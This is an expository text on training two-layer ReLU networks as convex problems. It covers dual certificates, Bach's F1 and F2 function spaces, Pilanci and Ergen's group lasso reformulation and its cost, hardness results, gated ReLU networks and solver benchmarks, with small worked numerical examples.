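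An optimal network therefore has at most one direction for each activation pattern and sign. de Dios and Bruna (2020), in *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks*, use this argument for networks with penalised biases and extend it to continuous measures. They prove that every solution has finitely many neurons and that all solutions take their directions from the same finite set. But the number of activation patterns grows roughly like n^d, so their bound on the number of neurons in any solution is far weaker than the bound of n for the smallest solution.

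The result fails if biases are not penalised. For example, with one input and training examples at x = 1 and x = 2, the neuron (x − 1.5)₊ outputs 0 and 0.5. The pair ½(x − 1.4)₊ + ½(x − 1.6)₊ gives the same outputs and has the same path norm, 1. We could also divide the weight among any number of offsets between 1 and 2 with a weighted average of 1.5, or spread it continuously. Penalising the biases gives the pair a slightly larger penalty than the single neuron and so rules it out.

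Ergen and Pilanci show that networks that tie for the smallest norm can also predict differently on new inputs. Kumar and Haupt plot three different optimal fits with free biases. For data with one input variable, Nakhleh and Nowak find that solutions are unique for almost every data set only when the exponent p on each neuron's product of weights is below 1, which excludes the path norm, where p = 1.

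### The dual problem

To prove that a network is optimal, we need a lower bound on the objective of every possible network. The dual problem supplies one. Keep the loss ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)², and choose one number r_i for each training example such that

|Σ_i r_i (u·x_i)₊| ≤ λ for every direction u.

Let z be the outputs of any network. Weighting this inequality by the network's measure and adding over all directions gives r·z ≤ λ‖μ‖. The objective is therefore at least ½‖z − y‖² + r·z. As z varies, this expression is smallest at z = y − r, where it equals r·y − ½‖r‖². So every allowed r gives a lower bound, and the dual problem is to find the highest:

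maximise r·y − ½‖r‖², subject to the constraint above.

The dual problem has n variables and infinitely many constraints, one for each possible neuron. Its solution is the point closest to y in the convex set of vectors r that satisfy these constraints.

Pilanci and Ergen prove that, at or above the critical width, the highest lower bound equals the optimal value of the training problem. All the inequalities in the derivation must then be equalities, so r_i is the residual y_i − f(x_i), and the network can only use directions u for which Σ_i r_i (u·x_i)₊ is λ or −λ. The output weight for each direction has the same sign as this sum.

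For the targets (3, −4) and λ = 1, the optimal outputs are (2, −3), so the loss is 1, the penalty is 5 and the objective is 6. The residuals are r = (1, −1), and the lower bound is 7 − 1 = 6, which proves optimality. For a direction u = (p, q), the sum in the constraint is p₊ − q₊. It reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and −1 only at (0, 1), so no optimal network contains any other neuron.

The dual can also bound how far a poor network is from the optimum. The best single neuron has direction (0, 1) and magnitude −3, which gives an objective of 8 and residuals (3, −1). These violate the constraint at direction (1, 0), where the sum is 3. Dividing the residuals by 3 satisfies every constraint and gives a lower bound of about 3.8, so the network is at most about 4.2 above the optimum (the true difference is 2). Pilanci and Ergen point out that we can judge a network trained by gradient descent this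 way. However, checking the constraints requires finding the direction with the largest sum, which brings back the difficulty of training.

### Adding one neuron at a time

A violated constraint identifies a neuron that would lower the objective. Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues (2006), in *Convex Neural Networks*, based a training algorithm on this. They had set out to explain why large networks seemed to reach similar errors from different random starting weights. They did not settle that question, but they noticed that if a network contains every possible hidden neuron, only the output weights remain to be learned and the problem is convex. Their neurons used the sign function or tanh rather than the ReLU, with a penalty on the absolute values of the output weights. The algorithm starts with a constant and then repeats three steps:

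1. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each training prediction. For squared loss this is the residual, apart from its sign.
2. Find the neuron whose outputs correlate most strongly with these derivatives. Stop if the correlation does not exceed λ.
3. Otherwise add the neuron and refit all the output weights.

If the search in step 2 is exact, the algorithm stops only at a global optimum. In our ReLU example, if we start from the single neuron with direction (0, 1), the search finds (1, 0), where the sum is 3. Refitting gives outputs (2, −3), and no sum then exceeds 1, so the algorithm stops. For the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, Bengio and colleagues also proved that n + 1 neurons are enough.

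With sign neurons, step 2 requires the linear classifier with the smallest weighted error, which is NP-hard to find when the number of inputs can grow. An exact search takes about n³ operations with two inputs and about n^d log n with d inputs. Bengio and colleagues tried minimising a weighted hinge loss instead, as a convex approximation, but on a simple data set this did not reliably come close to the optimum. Results improved when they also adjusted the input weights of the existing neurons after each addition. They could confirm this only with two inputs, where they could compute the exact solution.

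### Bach's two function spaces

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, applied this approach to ReLU networks with penalised biases and studied which functions they can represent with a small norm. The path norm leads to the ℓ1-type space F₁, which contains every function ∫ (u·x)₊ dμ(u) whose measure μ has finite total variation. Several measures may represent the same function, and the function's variation norm is the smallest of their total variations.

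A squared penalty on the output weights gives a different space, F₂. Fix a probability distribution π over directions, such as the uniform one, and describe the output weights by a density p, so that f(x) = ∫ p(u)(u·x)₊ dπ(u). In F₁ the penalty on this representation is ∫ |p| dπ. In F₂ the squared norm of f is the smallest value of ∫ p² dπ over all densities that represent f. In practice, we can approximate F₂ by drawing many input weight vectors at random, freezing them and training only the output weights with a squared penalty. Weight decay on both layers leads to F₁ instead, because the input weights are trained and penalised too.

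F₂ is a kernel space, meaning that we can compute with it through a function k that compares pairs of inputs. For uniformly distributed directions,

k(x, x′) = ∫ (u·x)₊(u·x′)₊ dπ(u) = ‖x‖‖x′‖ [sin θ + (π₀ − θ) cos θ] / (2π₀D),

where θ is the angle between the inputs, D is their number of entries, including any appended constant, and π₀ = 3.14… . The trained function has the form Σ_i c_i k(x_i, x). We know the n functions k(x_i, x) before training and only need to find their coefficients. With squared loss, this means solving n linear equations. In F₁ we also need at most n neurons, but we don't know which ones.

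The two norms differ most for functions that depend on only a few directions. Suppose we spread a total weight of 1 evenly over a patch that contains a fraction ε of all directions. The density there is 1/ε, so ∫ |p| dπ = 1 but ∫ p² dπ = 1/ε, which is 100 for a patch of 1 percent. As the patch shrinks to a point, the function approaches a single neuron, whose variation norm is at most 1, while ∫ p² dπ grows without limit. Bach notes that a single ReLU neuron generally does not belong to F₂. Every function in F₂ belongs to F₁, and its F₁ norm is no larger than its F₂ norm. This difference underlies the statistical advantage that F₁ can have over kernel methods.

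### The hard step

Bach trains in F₁ with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, also called conditional gradient, which constrains the variation norm to be at most δ instead of adding a penalty. Each step replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the current function and minimises that over all functions satisfying the constraint. A linear function on a convex set attains its minimum at an extreme point, so a single neuron multiplied by δ or −δ solves this linear problem. The new function is 1 − ρ times the old one plus ρ times this scaled neuron, with ρ = 2/(t + 1) at step t.

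For a smooth loss, the loss after t steps exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times δ²/t, so the infinite number of variables does not slow convergence. The same method shows that a network with on the order of (γ/ε)² neurons can approximate any function of variation norm γ with a root-mean-square error of ε.

These guarantees depend on solving

maximise |Σ_i r_i (u·x_i)₊| over unit directions u

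at every step. This is the same search that the dual certificate requires. The terms with positive r_i are convex in u and the terms with negative r_i are concave, so the sum can have many local maxima.

Bach gives the problem a geometric form. Each input is multiplied by the size of its residual to give a vector s_i = |r_i|x_i. For the examples with positive residuals, the sums Σ_i b_i s_i with each b_i between 0 and 1 form a shape called a zonotope. The examples with negative residuals form a second zonotope in the same way. The maximum equals the Hausdorff distance between the two, which is the greatest distance from a point in either shape to the other shape. For the residuals (3, −1) in our example, the shapes are the line segments from the origin to (3, 0) and to (0, 1). The point (3, 0) lies at distance 3 from the other segment, in the direction (1, 0), which gives the input weights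 of the neuron to add.

Computing this distance is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it to within a constant factor. Bach tried replacing the zonotopes with ellipsoids, which we can handle in polynomial time, but the approximation is accurate only to within a factor of about √d. This error can exceed a small gap between the two zonotopes. He left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm preserves the statistical guarantees of F₁.

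The sum above is itself a two-layer ReLU network, with u as its input, the training inputs x_i as its input weights and the residuals r_i as its output weights. An exact search that checks every activation pattern takes about n^d steps, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 examples and ten inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on d, even just to decide whether such a network ever has a positive output. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems. This is a worst-case result, and the residuals on real data may be easier. But if the search is only approximate, stopping no longer proves that the trained network is optimal.

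Changing the penalty can remove the difficulty. *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models* (2021) studies penalties on |p| raised to a power between those of F₁ and F₂. For any fixed power above 1, the number of random neurons needed to approximate the problem grows only polynomially with n, so learning is tractable. This guarantee does not cover the path norm, where the power is 1. Pilanci and Ergen handle that case by grouping the directions by activation pattern, which gives a finite convex program of manageable size when d is small.

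## Writing the training problem as a finite group lasso

A ReLU neuron has only finitely many patterns of being on or off across the n training examples. Pilanci and Ergen used this to rewrite training as a finite convex program, a group lasso with some extra constraints. If the network is wide enough, the program has the same optimal value as training with weight decay, and a simple formula converts its solution into network weights. However, the program's size can grow exponentially with the input dimension.

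We again assume that the network has no biases, or that its biases are penalised weights on a constant input of 1.

### Activation patterns

Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per example. A neuron's activation pattern is a list of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each example where w·x_i ≥ 0. We number the possible patterns g = 1, …, P and write D_g for the diagonal matrix with pattern g on its diagonal. Multiplying by D_g keeps the values for the examples that are on and replaces the others with zero. For any w with pattern g, the neuron's outputs on the training examples are therefore

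(Xw)₊ = D_g X w,

which is linear in w. The ReLU is only nonlinear when w moves from one pattern to another.

The weight vectors with pattern g, together with their boundary, form the set C_g. It contains every w with w·x_i ≥ 0 for the examples that are on and w·x_i ≤ 0 for those that are off. In matrix form, this condition is (2D_g − I)Xw ≥ 0. C_g is a convex cone because the sum of any two members, or a positive multiple of one, is also in C_g.

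We will use one small example throughout the construction, with a one-dimensional input, no bias and λ = 0.5. The training inputs are 1 and −1, with targets 2 and 1. A neuron with positive weight w is active only on the first example, and one with negative w only on the second, so the activation patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the corresponding cones are the half-lines w ≥ 0 and w ≤ 0.

Zeger and Pilanci give an example with three training points in the plane, (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). The first two points lie in the same direction from the origin, so every neuron is active on both or on neither. Of the eight activation patterns, only (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0) can occur. We can ignore the last one, because a neuron that is off at all three points has no effect on the training loss.

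### The program and the theorem

Each pattern gets two blocks of d coefficients. Block p_g stands for neurons with a positive output weight and block q_g for neurons with a negative one. The program is

minimise ½‖Σ_g D_g X(p_g − q_g) − y‖² + λ Σ_g (‖p_g‖ + ‖q_g‖),

subject to p_g and q_g lying in C_g for every g.

The predictions are linear in the blocks, the penalty is the group lasso penalty, and the constraints are linear inequalities, so the problem is convex. It has 2dP variables and 2nP inequalities.

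An ordinary group lasso has no such constraints, and removing them can lower the minimum. In the earlier example, with x_1 = (1, 0), x_2 = (0, 1) and targets (3, −4), the smallest path norm that fits the data exactly is 7. For the pattern with both examples on, the block p = (3, −4) would also fit exactly, with a length of 5. But this block violates the constraint at x_2, and no network can fit the data with a path norm of 5, because a neuron with a positive output weight cannot contribute −4 to a prediction.

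The critical width m* is the smallest number of nonzero blocks in any optimal solution of the convex program. Pilanci and Ergen's theorem states that for any width m ≥ m*, the convex program and the weight decay problem have the same optimal value, so the program is an exact reformulation.

To recover the network, we turn each nonzero block into one neuron:

- a block p_g gives w = p_g/√‖p_g‖ and v = √‖p_g‖;
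- a block q_g gives w = q_g/√‖q_g‖ and v = −√‖q_g‖.

The square roots give w and v the same size, √‖p_g‖, so the neuron's weight decay penalty is λ‖p_g‖, the same as the block's penalty in the convex program.

In the two-point example each block is a single number, with p_1 and q_1 at least zero and p_2 and q_2 at most zero. The predictions are z_1 = p_1 − q_1 at x = 1 and z_2 = q_2 − p_2 at x = −1. Using both blocks of a pattern would add to the penalty without improving the fit, so the program reduces to minimising

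½(z_1 − 2)² + 0.5|z_1| + ½(z_2 − 1)² + 0.5|z_2|.

This is two separate lasso problems with one variable each. As in the earlier group lasso calculation, the solution moves each target towards zero by λ, which statisticians call soft-thresholding. The predictions are therefore (1.5, 0.5). The loss is 0.25, the penalty is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the objective is 1.25. Two blocks are nonzero, and they give these neurons:

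| Block | w | v | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_1 = 1.5 | 1.225 | 1.225 | 1.5 | 0 |
| p_2 = −0.5 | −0.707 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.5 |

The four squared weights add up to 4, so the weight-decay term is (0.5/2) × 4 = 1, as expected. The critical width is 2. A network with one neuron can lower the objective only to 1.375, by fitting only the first example. If we raise λ to 1, the second neuron disappears, and at λ = 2 the first does too.

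A solver may return more blocks than necessary. For example, a weight vector on the boundary between two cones belongs to both, so the solution may split one neuron between two blocks. Zeger and Pilanci describe a pruning method that removes such redundancy. If the blocks' contributions to the training predictions are linearly dependent, we can scale some blocks up and others down without changing any prediction. At an optimum, this rescaling also leaves the total penalty unchanged, because otherwise rescaling in one direction or the other would lower it. We can therefore continue until a block reaches zero. Repeating this until the remaining contributions are linearly independent leaves at most n blocks.

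*The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) extends the theorem to any convex loss and to other activations made of two linear pieces, such as leaky ReLU and the absolute value. For these, D_g contains the slope of the negative piece in place of zero.

### Deriving the program from the dual

Pilanci and Ergen derive the program in three steps from the dual problem for infinitely many neurons, which is to maximise r·y − ½‖r‖² subject to |Σ_i r_i (u·x_i)₊| ≤ λ for every unit direction u.

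1. **Split the constraint by pattern.** Within C_g, the sum Σ_i r_i (u·x_i)₊ equals r·D_g X u, which is linear in u. The constraint holds if, for every pattern, the largest value of r·D_g X u over vectors u in C_g of length at most 1 does not exceed λ, and the same is true with −r in place of r. This gives 2P conditions. Each involves maximising a linear function over a convex set, which is easy, whereas the original search over all directions is not.

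2. **Turn each maximum into a minimum.** By convex duality, the maximum for pattern g equals the smallest value of ‖Xᵀ D_g r + Xᵀ(2D_g − I)α‖ over lists α of n nonnegative numbers. This minimum is at most λ if some α brings the length down to λ or less. We can therefore add a list α_g to the variables for each condition and simply require the length to be at most λ. The dual now has finitely many variables and constraints.

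3. **Take the dual again.** For each condition on r we introduce a vector p_g and add the term λ‖p_g‖ − p_g·(Xᵀ D_g r + Xᵀ(2D_g − I)α_g) to the objective. This term is never negative when the condition holds, so the new maximum is an upper bound on the old one. The conditions on −r get vectors q_g in the same way. We then maximise over α_g and r and look for the p_g and q_g that give the lowest bound.

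The last step produces both the constraints and the loss. If any entry of (2D_g − I)X p_g were negative, increasing the matching entry of α_g would make the bound infinite, so p_g must lie in the cone C_g. The same holds for q_g. Maximising over r gives ½‖y − Σ_g D_g X(p_g − q_g)‖², and the terms λ‖p_g‖ and λ‖q_g‖ remain as the penalty, so the result is the group lasso above. The lowest bound equals the dual optimum because setting r and every α_g to zero satisfies all the conditions strictly.

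The dual optimum is a lower bound on the objective of every network, and the recovered network attains it, so the recovered network is optimal. In the two-point example, the residuals are r = (2 − 1.5, 1 − 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5). The sum in the dual constraint is 0.5 for both u = 1 and u = −1. This equals λ, as the theory requires for each direction the solution uses. The dual value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − ½ × 0.5 = 1.25, the same as the training objective.

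Zeger and Pilanci also mention a shorter proof. Merging neurons that share an activation pattern and an output sign, as in the earlier sparsity argument, turns any network into an allowed set of blocks with the same training predictions and no larger penalty. No network can therefore have a lower objective than the convex program's minimum, and the recovery formula shows that a wide enough network achieves this minimum. The longer proof through the dual also gives a test of optimality with finitely many conditions, one for each pattern and sign.

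To test how often ordinary training finds the optimum, Pilanci and Ergen fitted the points x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 with targets 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, using a penalised bias. They ran stochastic gradient descent ten times each with 8, 15 and 50 neurons. Runs with 8 neurons got stuck above the optimum, although five are enough for an optimal network on five examples. More runs reached the optimum as the width increased.

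### Counting the patterns

Each training example defines a plane through the origin of the weight space, where w·x_i = 0. Together these planes cut the space into regions, one for each activation pattern. Let r now be the rank of X, meaning the number of independent directions in the data. The number of patterns is at most

P ≤ 2 Σ_{k=0}^{r−1} C(n−1, k),

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The rank appears instead of d because any part of w that is perpendicular to all the inputs has no effect on the pattern.

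The formula comes from adding one plane at a time. The existing planes divide the new plane into pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. The largest possible number of regions, N(n, r), therefore satisfies N(n, r) = N(n−1, r) + N(n−1, r−1), as does the sum above. The bound is exact when the inputs have no special alignment. Zeger and Pilanci's three points give four patterns instead of six because two of the points are aligned.

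| Examples (n) | Rank (r) | Largest number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 100 | 3 | 9,902 |
| 100 | 10 | about 4 × 10¹² |
| 50 | 50 | 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ |

The last row is typical of small image datasets, which have fewer images than pixels per image. If the inputs are linearly independent, all 2ⁿ patterns can occur.

The papers also quote the simpler bound 2r(e(n−1)/r)^r, which shows the growth rate more clearly but can be far too high. With n = 100 and r = 10, it gives about 4 × 10¹⁵, a thousand times the count in the table.

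Ergen and Pilanci stress that P counts the patterns of one neuron. Earlier exact methods searched over the patterns of all m neurons jointly, which gives up to P^m combinations. With three examples of rank 2 and ten neurons, that is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. The convex program has 12 blocks whatever the width, which is its main advantage over brute force.

### What "polynomial time" means here

Pilanci and Ergen describe the program as solvable in polynomial time. Their bound on the cost for a standard interior-point solver is proportional to

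d³ r³ (n/r)^(3r).

The power 3r arises because the number of patterns grows like (n/r)^r and the solver's running time grows with the cube of the number of variables. The bound is polynomial in n for any fixed r, but its degree depends on r. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the bound by 2^(3r), which is 64 for r = 2 and about a billion for r = 10. With 100 examples and ten independent inputs, the program could have nearly 8 × 10¹³ variables, too many to write down in practice.

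In some convolutional networks, the small filter size keeps the rank of the data matrix low. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels of a grey image has nine weights, so the matrix of image patches has rank at most 9, however large the image is. Pilanci and Ergen show that for a simple network of this kind, the same program applies with each patch treated as an example. The polynomial bound on training time still has degree 27 in the number of patches.

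Pilanci and Ergen stated that no formulation can avoid the exponential dependence on r unless P = NP, citing a hardness result by Boob, Dey and Lan for networks with two neurons. That result concerns training without a penalty, so it does not settle the question for weight decay. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (Wang and Pilanci, 2023) proved that, with weight decay, it is NP-hard to find a network whose penalised objective is within about 0.6 percent of the optimum when the number of inputs can grow. This result covers the hinge loss and the problem of classifying every example with a margin of at least 1 with the smallest weight-decay penalty.

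The proof uses data in which every label is +1, so there are no classes to separate and the difficulty lies entirely in finding the network with the smallest penalty. The dual variables r_i are then nonnegative, and the largest value of Σ_i r_i (u·x_i)₊ over unit directions u equals the largest value of ‖Σ_{i in S} r_i x_i‖ over all subsets S of the examples, because the best u for a given subset points along its weighted sum. Checking the dual constraint therefore means finding the subset with the longest weighted sum. This has the same form as Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them.

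Wang and Pilanci also show that training is easier for some datasets. If inputs from the same class never have a negative inner product and inputs from different classes never have a positive one, two neurons are enough, one for each class. Their weights can be found by solving small convex problems, without listing patterns. If only the condition on different classes holds, a randomised polynomial-time method adapted from an approximation for Max-Cut gets within about 25 percent of the optimum. For general data, their guarantee depends on the geometry of the training set.

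The theorem is compatible with the result that training without a penalty is NP-hard even for a fixed number of inputs, because the two results differ in network width as well as in the penalty. Zeger and Pilanci note that unpenalised training also takes polynomial time in a fixed dimension once the network is wide enough, but can be NP-hard below that width. The convex program likewise guarantees an optimal network only at or above the critical width.

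### Trained networks as mixtures of linear models

In the program, an optimally trained network's predictions on its training data are sums of local linear models. Each block is a linear model that applies to the examples in its pattern and contributes zero elsewhere. The penalty sets most blocks to zero, so the network is a sparse mixture of these models. Training is equivalent to copying the data once for each pattern, with the rows outside that pattern set to zero, and then running a constrained group lasso on the enlarged table [D_1X, …, D_PX].

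In Zeger and Pilanci's three-point example, one linear model can apply to all three points, another to the first two, and another to the third. If the targets are roughly linear with no sign changes, a single model for all three may be enough. If the third point behaves differently, the solution can include a separate model for it, which increases the penalty.

The theorem concerns the training examples and does not by itself bound test error. It holds for any targets, including random ones, for which no network can predict well on new data. The program also does not determine which neurons are active on a new input. Two weight vectors in the same cone are active on the same training examples, but on a new input one may be active and the other inactive. Pilanci and Ergen wrote that the sparsity "facilitates better generalization". This is plausible, since sparse models often generalise well,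 but they offered it as an interpretation and did not prove a bound.

### A smaller program that is still hard

A convex problem can be hard to solve even when it is small. Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, give an exact reformulation that avoids listing patterns. For each neuron they write Xw = α − β, where α and β are nonnegative vectors of length n and, for each example i, at most one of α_i and β_i is nonzero. Then α is the neuron's output and β is the size of the negative part that the ReLU removes.

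They stack α, β, w and v into one vector for each neuron, multiply this vector by its own transpose, and add up the resulting matrices over all neurons. The network's predictions are entries of the total matrix, because they are sums of products of α and v. Weight decay is a sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. Training is therefore convex in this matrix, provided we can describe which matrices are possible. The part involving α and β must be completely positive, meaning it is a sum of products of nonnegative vectors with their own transposes.

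With 100 examples, ten inputs and one output, the matrix has 211 rows and columns, or about 22,000 distinct entries, compared with up to 8 × 10¹³ variables in the group lasso. The matrix's size does not depend on the width or the number of patterns. However, optimising over completely positive matrices is NP-hard in general, so the difficulty now comes from the constraint rather than the number of variables. Their theorem guarantees equivalence only above a minimum width, which can be as large as 20,099 in this case, whereas the earlier geometric argument shows that 100 neurons are enough for an optimal network.

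Prakhya and colleagues relax the constraint to get a problem they can solve in polynomial time. They require only that the total matrix has no negative eigenvalues and that the entries involving α and β are nonnegative. The solution of this convex relaxation may not correspond to any network, so a rounding step produces the weights, though it is not guaranteed to find the best network.

### Why deeper networks need a different penalty

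Weight decay does not lead to a convex problem in the same way when there are more than two layers. A parallel network adds up the outputs of several separate networks, or branches, so a two-layer network is a parallel network with one neuron per branch. Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, analyse branches with L layers each. If we rescale the layers so that only the output weights carry a branch's magnitude s, the branch's smallest possible weight decay is (L/2)s^(2/L). For two layers this is s, the path norm. For three layers it is 1.5s^(2/3), which is not convex.

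Suppose that two different three-layer branches, each of magnitude 1, fit the data equally well. Either one alone has a penalty of 1.5. Their average uses both at magnitude 0.5 and fits at least as well when the loss is convex, but its penalty is 2 × 1.5 × 0.5^(2/3), or about 1.89. If the penalty were convex, it could not exceed 1.5 at the average.

Separate branches also matter, because the average of two standard deep networks is a parallel network with two branches, and a standard network of the same shape generally can't compute it. Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of this for linear networks with three or more layers and several outputs. Suppose the data require a linear map with singular values 3 and 1, and we limit the norm of the first of three layers to 1. By their formulas, the smallest penalty on the last layer of a standard network is then about 5.4, but the dual value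 is 4, because the dual describes a parallel network, which can fit the data with a smaller penalty.

With enough branches and a suitable penalty, the gap disappears at any depth. One option is to raise the norm of each layer to the power L instead of squaring it, which makes the smallest penalty on a branch proportional to s. In *Path Regularization*, Ergen and Pilanci (2021) instead multiply the squared weights along each path from input to output, add up the products within each branch and take the square root. Their penalty is the sum of these square roots over the branches. With two layers and one neuron per branch, it equals Σ_j ‖w_j‖|v_j|.

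For three layers, they derive a finite convex program whose groups are whole branches, so the penalty removes branches just as the two-layer penalty removes neurons. In a test with five examples and two inputs, stochastic gradient descent on a network with five branches reached objective values between 0.0027 and 0.0239 over five runs, while the convex program reached 0.0007. With 40 branches, gradient descent reached 0.0008 to 0.0009.

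The program is much larger because it must include the patterns of both hidden layers. If each branch has m_1 neurons in its first layer, the bound on computation time grows like n^(3(m_1+1)r). For data of rank r = 2 and m_1 = 3, the exponent is 24, compared with 6 for a two-layer network. Ergen and Pilanci reduce the rank by replacing the data with a low-rank approximation, and they bound the resulting increase in the objective. The increase is small if the discarded singular values are small compared with λ, so the method suits data that vary mainly in a few directions.

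## Solving the convex program on real data

The exact convex program has a block of weights for every activation pattern, and most datasets have far too many patterns to list. We can shrink the program by keeping only a random sample of patterns, which still gives a ReLU network, though it may not be optimal. We can also make the program easier to solve by dropping the cone constraints, but the solution is then a different kind of network that we have to convert to a ReLU network. Both methods work well on small datasets, though their guarantees rely on strong assumptions about the data.

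The networks again have no biases, or have penalised biases that act as weights on a constant input of 1.

### Sampling patterns and dropping constraints

To sample a pattern, we draw a random Gaussian vector h and record which training examples have h·x_i ≥ 0. We repeat this as many times as our compute budget allows, then solve the program with blocks for the sampled patterns only, which is equivalent to setting all the other blocks to zero. The remaining blocks still satisfy their cone constraints, so they convert to ReLU neurons in the usual way. The resulting network's objective is an upper bound on the optimum.

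Dropping the cone constraints while keeping every pattern gives a lower bound on the optimum. We then need only one block u_g = p_g − q_g per pattern, because ‖p_g − q_g‖ is never more than ‖p_g‖ + ‖q_g‖. The program becomes an ordinary group lasso:

minimise ½‖Σ_g D_g X u_g − y‖² + λ Σ_g ‖u_g‖.

In the earlier example with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), targets (3, −4) and λ = 1, the optimum is 6. If we sample just the pattern with only the second example on, the best objective is 8. If we keep every pattern but drop the constraints, the solution is a single block (2.4, −3.2) for the pattern with both examples on. Its loss is 0.5 and its penalty is 4, so the lower bound is 4.5.

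Many experiments use both shortcuts at once, and the result is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound. In the example, dropping the constraints from the one-pattern program leaves its minimum at 8, above the optimum.

### Gated ReLU networks and cone decomposition

Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, show that the program without cone constraints is equivalent to training a gated ReLU network with weight decay. This network computes

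f(x) = Σ_j v_j 1(h_j·x ≥ 0) (w_j·x),

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The gate vector h_j is fixed before training and determines when the neuron is on, and w_j determines its output. In an ordinary ReLU neuron, w_j does both. A gated neuron, unlike a ReLU neuron, can therefore contribute 2.4 to one example and −3.2 to another, as in the solution above.

Mishkin and colleagues use a cone decomposition to turn a gated solution into a ReLU network. They write each block as u_g = p_g − q_g, with both parts in the cone C_g, and turn each part into a ReLU neuron. The training predictions stay the same, but the penalty usually grows. In the example, (2.4, −3.2) splits into p = (2.4, 0) and q = (0, 3.2), which raises the penalty from 4 to 5.6. The ReLU network has an objective of 6.1, just above the optimum. The gated and ReLU networks may give different predictions on new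 inputs, because their neurons can be active in different regions of the input space.

If the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, a simple formula gives a decomposition that at most doubles the length of each block. With more examples, the cones can be very narrow, and the length can grow much more. In two dimensions, for example, a block of length 1 that points across a cone 10 degrees wide splits into two parts with a total length of about 11.5. Mishkin and colleagues prove that no constant limits this growth for all datasets. Some cones are completely flat and may allow no decomposition. Random sampling never selects these cones, and we can leave them out because each lies inside a wider one.

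Their general bound depends on κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of some subset of the training inputs. The shortest decomposition multiplies a block's length by at most 1 + 2κ. For a suitable set of patterns, the ReLU optimum T and the gated minimum G therefore satisfy

G ≤ T ≤ G + 2λκ Σ_g ‖u_g‖.

The bound can be loose. In the example, κ = 1, so the upper limit is 12.5, which is also the objective of a network that always outputs zero. The bound tightens as λ falls, and without a penalty the gated and ReLU problems have the same optimal value for a suitable set of patterns.

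### Solvers and benchmarks

Mishkin and colleagues developed R-FISTA, an accelerated proximal-gradient method, for the gated problem. Like PathProx, it alternates gradient steps on the loss with group-lasso shrinkage, but it adds momentum from the previous step. It needs on the order of 1/√ε steps to reach an error of ε, compared with 1/ε² for the basic subgradient method. R-FISTA also searches for a good step size, resets the momentum when it points the wrong way and rescales the data.

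An augmented Lagrangian method handles the ReLU problem with cone constraints. It adds a penalty for violating the constraints, solves the resulting problem with R-FISTA, adjusts the penalty on each constraint according to how much the solution violates it, and repeats. The successive solutions approach the cones from outside, so stopping early may leave some constraints slightly violated.

They compared these solvers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and the commercial solver MOSEK on 438 problems, pairing each of 73 UCI datasets with six penalty strengths. For SGD and Adam, they used the best of seven step sizes and three random seeds. R-FISTA solved half the gated problems about a hundred times faster than SGD and Adam. The augmented Lagrangian method solved 25 percent more of the ReLU problems than the best alternative. MOSEK often ran out of memory, even with three times as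 much memory as the other solvers. A problem counted as solved once the objective was within a factor of two of the best value found, so these results mainly measure how quickly each method reached a rough solution.

Solving the gated problem and then finding the shortest cone decomposition exactly was slower than solving the ReLU problem directly. An approximate decomposition was about a hundred times faster than the exact one and gave similar test accuracy.

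The convex solvers were not clearly more accurate than Adam on test data. On 20 UCI datasets, the convex ReLU networks had higher median test accuracy than networks trained with Adam on seven, the same on four and lower on nine. The table gives some of these results in percent, along with results for gated networks on images.

| Data | Network | Convex solver | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | ReLU | 87.8 | 94.8 | 90.1 |
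| Page-blocks | ReLU | 94.0 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Hill-valley | ReLU | 65.3 | 62.8 | 55.4 |
| Cardiotocography | ReLU | 89.9 | 36.5 | 88.9 |
| MNIST | Gated | 97.6 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gated | 56.4 | 50.1 | 54.3 |

The main benefit of the convex solver was reliability. Adam failed to fit the cardiotocography data, and the convex solver had no failure as large. In a separate test on synthetic data, four of ten SGD runs got stuck at poor solutions, while every convex run classified all the training examples correctly. But the convex program in that test included every pattern that SGD had visited, as well as 100 random ones, so it used information from ordinary training.

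### From a fixed kernel to the group lasso

Dwaraknath, Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *Fixing the NTK*, solve the gated problem by a different route that connects it to kernel methods. They replace the unsquared penalty with a squared one in which each block has its own weight η_g:

minimise ½‖Σ_g D_g X u_g − y‖² + (λ/2) Σ_g ‖u_g‖²/η_g.

For fixed η_g, the problem is kernel regression. The kernel is a weighted sum over activation patterns, where each pattern's term is the inner product of the two examples if both are active in that pattern, and zero otherwise.

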